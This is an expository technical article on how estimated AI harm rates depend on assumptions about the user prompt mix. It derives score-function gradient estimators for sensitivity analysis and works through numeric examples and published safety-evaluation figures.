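# How an estimated AI harm rate depends on the assumed mix of user prompts: sensitivity analysis with score-function gradients

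## What does a harm rate assume about the prompts users send?

A small share of a language model's responses are harmful. For example, they might help with a crime, harass someone, or encourage self-harm. A model's harm rate is the average frequency of harmful responses over the prompts it receives. Developers often want to estimate this rate before release, when they have no prompts from the public, so they have to assume what users will send. If more users ask for help with fraud than the developer assumed, the harm rate will be higher than estimated, even though the model hasn't changed.

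Sensitivity analysis measures how much a calculated result changes when an assumption behind it changes. One candidate tool for harm rates is the score-function estimator, which uses a single batch of graded responses to estimate how fast the rate changes with each assumption about users. Applying it requires an exact definition of the harm rate.

### The parts of the average

A prompt, written x, is everything the model sees before it responds. In a chat, this includes the earlier turns, so "yes, go on" after a recipe is a different prompt from "yes, go on" after a question about poisons. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use prompts of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations up to and including a user's message, then have a new model write the next reply.

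The model's reply to a prompt is random. A model normally picks each word by a weighted draw, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The harm function h(x) is the probability that a grader labels the model's response to prompt x harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity query-risk, and its measurements show why it has to be a probability. The paper tested five small models on 313 openly harmful requests from a public benchmark. When one of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a single response per request, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced harm at least once. So for most of those requests h(x) is small but not zero, and a single response will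 usually not reveal the risk.

A harm rate depends on how requests are worded as well as on their topic. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst paraphrase raised the probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 0.19. So even the harm rate for a single topic is an average over the ways people phrase their requests.

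The grader is usually another language model with written instructions, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses. Its mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared two such graders with human labels on 1,250 responses. GPT-5 agreed with the humans on 93% of labels, mostly because most responses were safe. But the humans agreed with only 23% of the labels it marked harmful, and it caught 48% of those they marked harmful, so it flagged about twice as much harm as they did. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 39% and 32%, so it flagged about a sixth less harm than the humans did. A harm rate is therefore always a rate of *graded* harm. Williams and colleagues describe their own rates as outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they validated but which may be imperfect.

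What remains is the users' side. The prompt distribution p_θ(x) is the probability of each prompt in some stream of use, where θ stands for the assumptions that may be wrong, such as the share of users who are attempting misuse. The harm rate is the average of the harm function over that distribution:

R(θ) = Σ p_θ(x) h(x), summed over all prompts x.

Each term in R multiplies p, which depends on the users, by h, which depends on the model and its grader. Retraining the model changes R through h, and a new group of customers changes it through p.

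A harm rate depends on which conversations are sampled and when. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data for improving models, and they left out business accounts, traffic from outside software, and conversations with file attachments, so their rates describe only the conversations that remained. Users' prompts also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) introduces the term "natural prompt distribution shift" for a measurable change in users' prompts after release, relative to the prompts in the model's instruction training. New tools, world events and the time of year can cause such changes, which is why Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

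### One percentage, three quantities

A published failure percentage can measure how often a model fails on a test, how often it fails in use, or how often it fails badly. These rates differ by large factors.

Test percentages come from an evaluation set, a collection of prompts written or selected to test a model, with no known sampling relation to what users send. People write some of these prompts by hand, generate others with a model, and take others from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, includes both results on an evaluation set of this last kind and estimates from a broadly representative sample of recent traffic, so readers can compare the two for a single model.

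| Type of violation | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures on representative traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0466% | 450 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0133% | 1,270 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.0471% | 142 |

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The traffic figure for harassment is a share of all responses, while the test figure is a share of responses to prompts chosen for that category. The rest arises because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Both effects vary in size by category, so no single factor converts one column into the other. The ranking of categories also changes, with violence having a far higher failure rate than sexual content on the test but a far lower one in traffic. The next model shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports harassment failures on 17.8% of challenging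 prompts and in about 0.056% of conversation turns on production-like traffic.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the default ChatGPT model, and the share of messages that broke its self-harm policy in simulated conversations with adversarial users rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in online experiments. Perhaps the new model got worse on conversations that few real users have, or perhaps the online measurement was too coarse to detect the change; OpenAI said it would investigate. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

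Better statistics on a test set do not correct for differences between its mix of prompts and the mix users send. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which is more uncertain. But "similar" here means similar to the benchmark, so if a quarter of the benchmark's questions are about weapons, a quarter of that wider universe is too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) states that its pooled harm figures weight each category by its share of the evaluation set, because that share determines how much the category contributes to the benchmark score.

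Evaluation sets are still useful because they can target behaviours too rare to measure in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that its traffic-based method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A targeted test can show that such a failure is possible and how readily it occurs under pressure, but not how often users will encounter it.

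A harm rate also depends on which levels of severity it counts. Hu and colleagues scored 1,250 responses from 0 (safe) to 3 (high) and found some harm in 141, or 11.3%. Of those, 95 were low, 39 medium and only 7 high, so the rate of high-severity harm was 0.6%. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so neither percentage measures how often harm occurs in actual use. To include severity in the harm rate R, one can let h(x) be the expected severity score instead of a probability, and the formula for R stays the same.

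*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms of that risk appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The most common severe form, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300, by Anthropic's account. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so the overall rate depends on the share of conversations about those topics.

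### An example with four kinds of prompt

An invented example with four prompt categories makes that dependence easy to compute. Each category is a labelled group of prompts with a share w of traffic and its own harm rate r. The harm rates are in units that developers use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns.

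| Prompt category | Share of traffic | Harmful responses per 100,000 prompts in the category | Contribution to R, per 100,000 | Part of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 5 | 4.85 | 15% |
| Emotionally sensitive | 2% | 100 | 2.00 | 6% |
| Borderline dual-use | 0.9% | 500 | 4.50 | 14% |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20.00 | 64% |
| **All prompts** | **100%** | | **31.35** | |

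Dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a particular toxin works, can serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. Multiplying each category's share by its rate and adding the results gives R = 31.35 harmful responses per 100,000 prompts. On a service with a million prompts a day, that would be about 314 harmful responses a day, 200 of them (64%) from the thousand prompts that attempt misuse.

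Every number in the "share of traffic" column is an assumption. The developer might have got the 0.1% by running a classifier on last quarter's conversations, which involved an older model and perhaps a different mix of users. If the true share of misuse attempts is 0.2%, with the extra 0.1% taken from ordinary traffic, R is 51.3. If instead emotionally sensitive prompts make up 4% of traffic rather than 2%, again at the expense of ordinary prompts, the error is twenty times larger as a share of traffic but moves R only to 33.25.

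With four rows, an evaluator can try each change by hand. A real evaluation involves far more assumptions about users, such as which languages they write in, how long their conversations run, and how many of them rephrase a request after a refusal. The evaluator must also estimate the harm rates from a limited set of graded responses, and would like to use that same set to find which assumption most changes R, without collecting new responses for every alternative. Three mathematical ideas come up repeatedly in attempts to do this.

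The *derivative* of R with respect to an assumption is how much R changes per unit of change in the assumption, for very small changes. When traffic moves from the ordinary category to deliberate misuse, the derivative is 20,000 − 5 = 19,995, so moving 0.01% of traffic adds about 2 harmful responses per 100,000.

An *importance weight* is the ratio of a prompt's probability in deployment to its probability in the sample, and it corrects an average taken over the wrong mix of prompts. If an evaluator tests equal numbers of prompts from the four categories, the plain average is 5,151 per 100,000, about 164 times the true rate. Weighting each ordinary prompt by 0.97/0.25 = 3.88, each misuse attempt by 0.001/0.25 = 0.004, and prompts in the other two categories likewise brings the average back to 31.35. The correction is exact here only because the example supplies the true shares and assumes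 that the test prompts in each category have the same harm rate as users' prompts in that category.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over prompts drawn from the first distribution, of the natural logarithm of the prompt's probability in the first distribution divided by its probability in the second. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence from the assumed traffic to the evaluator's equal-shares test is 1.23 nats. Doubling the misuse attempts in the assumed traffic raises the harm rate by 64%, yet the divergence from the doubled traffic to the assumed traffic is only about 0.0004 nats, a shift that few people would notice in a log of conversations.

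## How can the effect of a changed prompt mix be estimated from one sample?

The score-function estimator needs only a sample of prompts from the assumed distribution and one graded response to each. The evaluator multiplies each grade by a number describing how the prompt's probability changes with an assumption θ, then averages the products to estimate the derivative dR/dθ.

### The derivation

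Take θ to be a single number for now. The harm rate is

R(θ) = Σ p_θ(x) h(x).

Only p_θ(x) depends on θ, so moving the derivative inside the sum leaves h(x) as it was:

dR/dθ = Σ h(x) · dp_θ(x)/dθ.

This is correct, but an evaluator cannot yet estimate it by sampling. A sample average weights each prompt by how often it turns up, so every term in the sum has to contain the factor p_θ(x). Multiplying and dividing by p_θ(x) puts it there:

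dR/dθ = Σ p_θ(x) · h(x) · [dp_θ(x)/dθ ÷ p_θ(x)].

By the chain rule, the bracket is the derivative of log p_θ(x). This is the score, s(x). It is the proportional change in a prompt's probability per unit of θ, so it is positive for prompts that become more common as θ rises and negative for prompts that become rarer. The sum is now an ordinary average over prompts:

dR/dθ = average of h(x) · s(x).

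Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts x₁, …, xₙ from p_θ, gets one response to each, and records a grade yᵢ of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimator is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ · s(xᵢ).

The evaluator sees the grade of a single response to prompt xᵢ, not h(xᵢ) itself. The average grade over repeated responses to the same prompt is h(xᵢ), so the estimator is unbiased: its average over many repeated samples equals the true derivative. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) give the same derivation for any function of a random input in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*.

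Importance weights lead to the same formula. If θ rises by a small amount δ, the evaluator can correct the old sample by weighting each prompt by p_{θ+δ}(x)/p_θ(x), which is roughly 1 + δ·s(x), where s(x) is the score. Subtracting the unweighted harm rate from the weighted one and dividing by δ leaves the average of harm times score. Statisticians call each weight a likelihood ratio, so the estimator is also known as the likelihood-ratio estimator.

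### When the steps are valid

The derivative of a finite sum is the sum of the derivatives, provided that each term has one. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive a huge but finite number of prompts, so for text, swapping the derivative and the sum requires only that each prompt's probability be differentiable in θ.

When the harm rate is an infinite sum or an integral over prompts, its derivative can't always be moved inside the sum or integral. *Optimization and Sensitivity Analysis of Computer Simulation Models* (Kleijnen and Rubinstein, 1996) gives a sufficient condition for doing so. In the notation used here, |h(x)·dp_θ(x)/dθ| must stay below some fixed function of x for every θ in the range of interest, and that function must have a finite sum or integral. The dominated convergence theorem then permits the move. Harm probabilities never exceed 1, so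 only the prompt distribution could break the condition.

Dividing by p_θ(x) is the more dangerous step, because it fails for any prompt whose assumed probability is zero. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the failure with a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average of x is θ/2, so its true derivative with respect to θ is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. The formula misses the new values that raising θ adds at the top of the range, because the old distribution never produces them.

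The same error can occur with prompts. Suppose a developer assumes nobody will write in Welsh, and asks what happens as the Welsh share θ rises from zero and the shares of all other prompts shrink proportionally. The true derivative is the harm rate on Welsh prompts minus R. But the sample contains no Welsh prompts, and every prompt in it has a score of −1. The estimate is therefore −R, or −31.35 per 100,000 in the example, however harmful the model's Welsh responses are. Drawing more prompts from the assumed distribution can't fix this, so the developer has to get Welsh prompts from somewhere else.

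### One set of grades for every assumption

The evaluator does not need to know how h works. Arsham, Feuerverger and colleagues (1989), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the “What If” Problem in Simulation Analysis*, count this among the method's main advantages, since the outcome of a simulation is often not a smooth function of its inputs. One of their examples is the lifetime of a machine with several redundant chains of parts, which runs until every chain has at least one broken part. For a language model, h includes the random choice of words, any safety filters and the grader. The evaluator can treat all of this as a black box, and so can test a model that is available only through a paid interface.

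Computing the score requires knowing how a prompt's probability depends on θ, but not the full probability, which nobody can write down. If θ affects only the shares of prompt categories, then p_θ(x) is the category's share times the probability of the prompt within its category. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the within-category term, which does not contain θ. The evaluator then needs only a category label for each prompt.

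This also makes the method usable on logged conversations. L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, points out that it applies to real systems as well as simulated ones, as long as one knows the distribution of the random inputs and can observe those inputs.

Each additional assumption has its own score, but the same grades are reused. With 10,000 prompts and 40 assumptions, the evaluator needs 10,000 graded responses and 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Kleijnen and Rubinstein report that the method can handle hundreds of parameters in simulations of queues and similar systems, adding 10–50% to the simulation's running time. The increase is probably much smaller for language models, because generating and grading a response takes far more computation than a step in a queue simulation.

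### Why not rerun the test with a different mix?

An evaluator could instead use a finite difference, which means measuring the harm rate R under the assumed mix and again under a slightly different mix, then dividing the change in R by the change in θ. Fu (2005), in *Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, calls this the brute-force method. It takes d + 1 samples for d parameters, or 2d if the evaluator moves each parameter both up and down. With 40 parameters and 10,000 prompts per sample, it would require 410,000 or 800,000 graded responses.

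Noise is a bigger problem than cost. If misuse attempts rise from 0.1% to 0.11% of traffic, replacing ordinary prompts, R in the example rises from 31.35 to 33.35 per 100,000. With two independent samples of a million prompts each, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 2.5 per 100,000, which is larger than the change. About one time in five, the evaluator would measure a lower harm rate in the sample with more misuse. A larger change in θ is easier to detect, but wherever R is not linear in θ, the result is no longer the slope at the assumed mix. Fu describes this trade-off between noise and bias, and advises erring towards larger changes for sensitivity analysis.

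Evaluators can reduce the noise by keeping most prompts and responses the same in both samples and replacing only a few. This resembles the simulation technique of common random numbers, which Arsham and colleagues say generally makes the estimated difference more accurate. Each assumption still needs its own replacement prompts, and a rerun is impossible with real users because the developer doesn't control how often they attempt fraud.

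The other main alternative is the pathwise derivative, which accounts for the effect of θ through changes in the input itself. The researcher writes x as a function of θ and a random number u whose distribution does not depend on θ. In a queue, for instance, a customer's service time can be −θ·log u, where θ is the mean. A slightly larger θ makes every service slightly longer, and the researcher can trace the resulting delays through the queue.

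Text does not change in this gradual way. Suppose θ is the share of misuse attempts and u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a misuse attempt sent if u ≤ θ and an ordinary prompt otherwise. For almost every u, a tiny change in θ does not change the prompt, so the pathwise derivative is zero, while the true derivative is 19,995 per 100,000. All of the effect comes from values of u at the boundary, where an ordinary prompt turns into a misuse attempt. Fu shows the same failure for a variable with two possible values, and L'Ecuyer for a queue with two possible service times; in both cases the likelihood-ratio method works. Yes-or-no grades cause a similar difficulty, because a grade jumps from 0 to 1.

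Pathwise derivatives are often the better choice where they apply. Glynn (1990) writes in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* that they are often more accurate, though harder to apply. Mohamed and colleagues compared estimators on simple functions of a normally distributed variable. They found that the score function usually had the highest variance for quadratic functions, but that no method was best everywhere. The reason to use the score-function estimator here is therefore that it suits text, not that it is precise.

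Fu also covers weak derivatives, a less familiar method that does suit discrete inputs. It expresses the derivative as a difference between averages over two distributions. For a shift from ordinary prompts to misuse attempts, those averages are the two categories' harm rates, 20,000 and 5. An evaluator who can collect as many prompts as needed from each category may well prefer this method. But it can require two further samples for every parameter, and it is of little help to someone who already has a single graded sample and wants to use it to answer many questions.

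### The gradient as a covariance

The average score over the prompt distribution is always zero. To see this, multiply each score by its probability and add up:

Σ p_θ(x) · s(x) = Σ dp_θ(x)/dθ = d/dθ Σ p_θ(x) = d/dθ (1) = 0.

Probabilities must add up to 1 for every θ, so if some prompts become more common, others must become rarer by the same total amount.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average score is zero, the second part vanishes, and

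dR/dθ = Cov(h(x), s(x)).

An assumption about users therefore affects R only to the extent that the prompts it makes more common are more or less harmful than average. If a model is equally likely to cause harm on every prompt, no change in the mix can affect R. Even a large shift can have no effect. For example, the derivative would be zero if half of all users switched from typing to dictation and dictated prompts were as risky as typed ones.

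The covariance form also means that the size of the derivative cannot exceed the standard deviation of h times the standard deviation of the score, an inequality that Mohamed and colleagues state for the general case. If every prompt in a category of the example carries the same risk, the limit for a proportional increase in misuse attempts is 20.03 per 100,000, and the actual derivative is 19.97. The two are close because almost all the variation in risk is between misuse attempts and everything else. No other change in the mix with the same standard deviation of the score could therefore move R noticeably faster.

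Subtracting a constant from every grade can reduce sampling error without changing the expected result, because the scores average to zero. Glynn and Olvera-Cravioto (2019), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Steady-State Parameters*, studied long simulations in which the plain estimator becomes noisier as the run gets longer. Subtracting the long-run average outcome before multiplying by the score keeps the noise from growing with the length of the run.

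### Reading the gradient from harmful cases

Developers often care more about proportional changes. A rise of 2 per 100,000 is small if R is 300 and large if R is 3. The proportional change in R per unit of θ is the derivative of log R, which is dR/dθ divided by R:

d log R/dθ = Σ [p_θ(x) · h(x) / R] · s(x).

The bracket is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the response was harmful. This follows from Bayes' rule, because p_θ(x)·h(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x and gets a harmful response, and R is the overall probability of a harmful response. The derivative of log R is therefore *the average score among harmful cases*.

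An evaluator can therefore collect the harmful responses, look up the score of the prompt behind each one, and take the mean. The harmless responses are still needed to estimate R and to check that the assumed shares match the sample. If the assumed mix is right, the average score over all prompts is zero, so a mean clearly different from zero for the prompts behind harmful responses shows that harm is concentrated in prompts that become more or less common as θ changes.

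If h(x) is an expected severity instead of a probability, the same formula holds with each case weighted by its severity. A response scored 3 then counts three times as much as a response scored 1.

### Category shares

For prompt categories, the scores are simple enough to work out by hand. Give each category k a log-weight θ_k, which can be any number, and define its share as

w_k = exp(θ_k) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

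Dividing by the total keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1. Raising θ_k by 0.01 increases category k's weight by about 1% relative to every other category, and the other categories' shares shrink in proportion to their size.

Differentiating log w_k gives the score for θ_k. It is 1 − w_k for a prompt in category k and −w_k for any other prompt. The estimator averages harm times score. The 1 applies only to prompts in the category and contributes w_k·r_k, while the −w_k applies to every prompt and contributes −w_k·R. Together,

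dR/dθ_k = w_k (r_k − R).

A category pushes the harm rate up if its own rate is above the average, and the size of the push also depends on how common it is. Dividing by R gives

d log R/dθ_k = w_k·r_k/R − w_k,

which is the category's share of harm minus its share of traffic.

Suppose an evaluator grades responses to two million prompts and the counts match the example exactly. The evaluator finds 627 harmful responses: 97 to ordinary prompts, 40 to emotionally sensitive ones, 90 to dual-use ones and 400 to misuse attempts. For the misuse log-weight, each of the 400 misuse cases has a score of 0.999 and each of the other 227 has a score of −0.001, so the average score is 0.637. Multiplying this average by R gives 19.97 per 100,000, the same as 0.001 × (20,000 − 31.35).

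| Prompt category | Share of harm | Share of traffic | Difference (d log R/dθ_k) | dR/dθ_k, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.5% | 97% | −0.815 | −25.6 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 6.4% | 2% | +0.044 | +1.4 |
| Borderline dual-use | 14.4% | 0.9% | +0.135 | +4.2 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 63.8% | 0.1% | +0.637 | +20.0 |

A 1% increase in the weight of misuse attempts thus adds about 0.2 harmful responses per 100,000, or 0.64% of the harm rate. The earlier derivative of 19,995 measures the same sensitivity per unit of traffic moved instead of per proportional increase.

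The four derivatives in the last column add up to zero, because raising every log-weight by the same amount leaves all the shares unchanged. The derivative for ordinary prompts, −25.6, is the largest in magnitude only because the other three add up to +25.6, so its size doesn't show that the ordinary share is the assumption to worry about. Increasing the ordinary weight by 1% has almost the same effect as cutting the other three by 1%, and most of the resulting drop in harm comes from the misuse attempts.

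Whether more prompts of a given type would raise or lower R also depends on the assumed mix. Emotionally sensitive prompts have a harm rate of 100 per 100,000, about three times the average, so more of them raise R. If misuse attempts made up 0.5% of traffic instead of 0.1%, with the extra taken from ordinary prompts, R would be 111 per 100,000. Emotionally sensitive prompts would then be safer than average, so more of them would lower R.

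### From queues and reactors to users

Several researchers found the estimator independently. Kleijnen and Rubinstein trace its use in simulation to four publications between 1967 and 1969, one of them by Rubinstein. Another, by Miller, concerned the design of stable nuclear reactors, according to Mohamed and colleagues.

The method became widely known in the 1980s through work on queues, networks and reliability. Rubinstein (1986), in *The score function approach for sensitivity analysis of computer simulation models*, showed that a single simulation run could be used to estimate both a system's sensitivities and its behavior at other parameter values. Reiman and Weiss presented the idea as a new method in *Sensitivity Analysis Via Likelihood Ratios* (1986), using the rate of random arrivals as their example. Their later article, *Sensitivity Analysis for Simulations via Likelihood Ratios*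 (1989), extends the method to discrete probabilities, which include category shares. Rubinstein's *Sensitivity Analysis and Performance Extrapolation for Computer Simulation Models* (1989) includes applications to reliability models.

Glynn, who also arrived at the method independently in 1986, wanted it mainly for design. His 1990 article opens with a computer that sends a fraction θ of its jobs to one storage device and the rest to another that runs at a different speed. The designer wants the θ that minimises the average time a job spends in the system. Mathematically, θ is much like the share of misuse attempts in a stream of prompts, except that the designer chooses it.

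Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, uses the same formula for the same purpose. Ronald Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE for neural networks that act partly at random. In REINFORCE, p_θ is the network's distribution over actions, θ is its adjustable weights, and reward replaces harm. The algorithm repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Applied to a language model, it would differentiate the probability of the model's responses, whereas a harm-rate analysis holds the model fixed and differentiates the probability of users' prompts.

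A developer cannot adjust users' habits to minimise harm, so the gradient is useful here for measuring how the estimated harm rate responds to the prompt mix, not for optimising that mix. The closest precedent is a second use of the method given in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation* (Glynn, 1987), which is to work out how errors in a simulation's estimated inputs affect its result. Measuring sensitivity also requires a more accurate gradient than optimisation does. An optimiser takes many small steps, and the random errors in individual gradients tend to cancel, but when a developer computes a single gradient from a single sample, its error remains in the result.

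## How are assumptions about users turned into parameters?

In the four-category example, the evaluator can compute a prompt's score from its category label alone. Other assumptions combine several properties of a prompt, such as how often people who write in Spanish attempt misuse. For these, the evaluator labels each prompt with a few features and lets only the distribution of those features change.

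### Features in place of text

Let v(x) be the features of prompt x. They might include its topic, its language, the user's apparent intent, the number of earlier user messages and the tools available to the model. The probability of the prompt is then

p_δ(x) = p_δ(v) · p(x | v).

The probability of a prompt is the probability of its combination of features multiplied by the probability of its exact text among prompts with that combination. The shift parameter δ moves the distribution of one feature away from the assumed one, and δ = 0 means no shift. Because δ appears only in the first factor, the score depends only on the features, just as a category score depends only on the category label.

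This works only if the text stays the same given the features. Suppose a new way of disguising dangerous requests spreads online. Misuse attempts then succeed more often without becoming more common, so no change in the features above describes what happened, and the evaluator would have to add a label for the disguise. (Whether the text in an evaluation set resembles real use within each category is a separate problem.)

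Published labelling schemes are a starting point, though most are coarse. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from four countries, applies OpenAI's scheme of 24 topic categories and notes that a broad grouping such as "Seeking Information" covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. *Safety Nudges* (2026) starts with the same 24 categories, then separates mental health from physical health and legal advice from financial advice in a second pass. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) presents a three-level scheme built from 1,193 conversations. A harm-rate analysis needs finer labels wherever risk varies a lot within a category, because a single label averages over the differences.

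### Shift functions and the conditional covariance

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a general way to turn features into shift parameters. In its running example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. A hospital can change its testing policy while its patients stay the same, so the evaluator wants to shift the testing rate and nothing else. W denotes the shifting feature (here, whether the doctor ordered a test), and Z denotes the features it depends on (here, the patient's age and disease).

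The method requires W to follow a *conditional exponential family*, which means that its distribution given Z has the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) · exp(η(Z)·T(W) − c(η(Z))).

- T(W), the sufficient statistic, is the number that the shift acts on. It is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no feature, and the count itself for a count.
- η(Z), the natural parameter, determines how common high values of T(W) are for each Z. For a yes-or-no feature it is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no.
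- g(W) is a baseline weight that does not depend on Z, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula looks restrictive, but any distribution over a finite set of categories fits it, and η can be any function of Z.

A *shift function* m(Z; δ) is the amount that the evaluator adds to η(Z), and it must be zero when δ is zero. Setting m = δ raises the log-odds of a test equally for all patients. This shift multiplies the probability of each value of W by exp(δ·T(W)) and then rescales the probabilities, an operation that *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026) calls exponential tilting. Using separate parameters for healthy and sick patients lets their testing rates change independently.

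The score follows from differentiating log P(W | Z) with respect to δ at δ = 0. The result is T(W) − c′(η(Z)). Since the average score within each group is zero, c′(η(Z)) must be the average of T(W) given Z, so

score = T(W) − average of T(W) given Z.

The score is therefore the amount by which the feature exceeds what Z would lead one to expect. Averaging harm times score gives

dR/dδ = average over Z of Cov(h(x), T(W) | Z).

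Thams and colleagues call this derivative the *shift gradient*. They prove the formula for any measure of loss and derive a second-order term for larger shifts. To compute the gradient, the evaluator groups prompts by Z, computes the covariance between harm and the feature inside each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of traffic. If Z has too many values to group by, the evaluator can use a regression to predict T(W) from Z and multiply each grade by the prediction error.

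### Three scores written out

| Assumption | Score of a prompt | Effect of a one-unit shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misuse attempts, w | 1 − w for a misuse attempt, −w for any other prompt | Multiplies the odds of a misuse attempt by 2.72 |
| Share of misuse attempts within one language, w_z | 1 − w_z for a misuse attempt in that language, −w_z for its other prompts, 0 for all other languages | Multiplies the odds by 2.72 in that language and leaves the language mix alone |
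| Number of earlier user messages, n | n minus its average | Multiplies the probability of each n by 2.72 to the power n, then rescales |

For a category share, Z is empty, and the score is the one already derived for category log-weights. A shift of δ = 1 raises misuse attempts from 0.1% to 0.27% of traffic, emotionally sensitive prompts from 2% to 5.3%, or ordinary prompts from 97% to 98.9%. Thams and colleagues defend the log-odds scale by comparing an event with a probability of 0.01% to one with a probability of 60%. Adding ten percentage points is plausible for the second but absurd for the first, whereas equal shifts in log-odds are more comparable. A developer who prefers to think in shares can convert each new share to exactly one δ. For example, doubling the share of misuse attempts corresponds to a δ of about 0.69.

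Real populations can differ by one unit. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied the same labelling scheme to several public collections of chatbot conversations. Information retrieval featured in 33.5% of conversations in WildChat and 57.8% in ShareGPT, a difference of 1.0 in log-odds.

**A conditional share.** Let W be whether a prompt is a misuse attempt, and Z its language. Suppose 80% of prompts are in English, misuse attempts make up 0.1% of prompts in every language, and the model responds harmfully to 15% of the English attempts and 40% of the others. The harm rate across all misuse attempts is still 20%, as in the example. Thams and colleagues show that when each value of Z has its own shift parameter, the derivative for each group is its share of traffic times the covariance within the group. If prompts that aren't misuse attempts carry the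 same risk in every language, the derivatives are 12.0 per 100,000 for English and 8.0 for the other languages. They add up to the 20.0 found earlier for misuse attempts as a whole, and non-English prompts, a fifth of traffic, account for two fifths of that total. A one-unit shift in the non-English parameter raises misuse attempts from 0.1% to 0.27% of non-English prompts, and from 0.1% to 0.13% of all traffic.

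Conditional shares are useful because people use chatbots differently in different languages. In an analysis of WildChat, *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that search was the main use in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, but not in German, English or Japanese.

Suppose the number of earlier user messages in a prompt averages three. If this count follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, a one-unit shift in the natural parameter (δ = 1) raises the average to 8.2. A distribution in which each count is three quarters as likely as the one before also averages three, but has a longer tail. A one-unit shift is impossible for this distribution, because each count would become about twice as likely as the one before and the probabilities could not add up to 1. Here δ must be below about 0.29. *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* states the general condition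 that the shifted natural parameter must stay within its permitted range.

A more natural unit is an increase of one message in the average count. Raising δ increases the average count at a rate equal to the variance of the count, so the change in R per extra message is Cov(h, n)/Var(n), the slope of the ordinary least-squares line through harm against n. If each earlier message adds 2 per 100,000 to the harm rate, dR/dδ is 6 per 100,000 for the Poisson distribution and 24 per 100,000 for the long-tailed one, but R rises by 2 per 100,000 per extra message in both. An evaluator who ranked assumptions by dR/dδ alone would rate conversation length four times as important for the long-tailed distribution, purely because of the units.

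### Where the extra prompts come from

When one share rises, others must fall. Researchers who study Bayesian networks, which are models built from tables of conditional probabilities, call this adjustment covariation. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (Leonelli, Görgen and Smith, 2015) compares several schemes. Proportional covariation shrinks all the other shares by the same factor, as the category score above does. Uniform covariation divides the remaining probability equally among the other categories.

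The choice can change the sign of the answer. Suppose emotionally sensitive prompts rise from 2% to 2.5% of traffic in the example.

| What makes room for them | New harm rate, per 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 31.83 | +0.48 |
| All other categories, proportionally | 31.70 | +0.35 |
| Dual-use prompts | 29.35 | −2.00 |

Uniform covariation would be useless here. It would make misuse attempts 32.5% of traffic and raise the harm rate to about 6,700 per 100,000.

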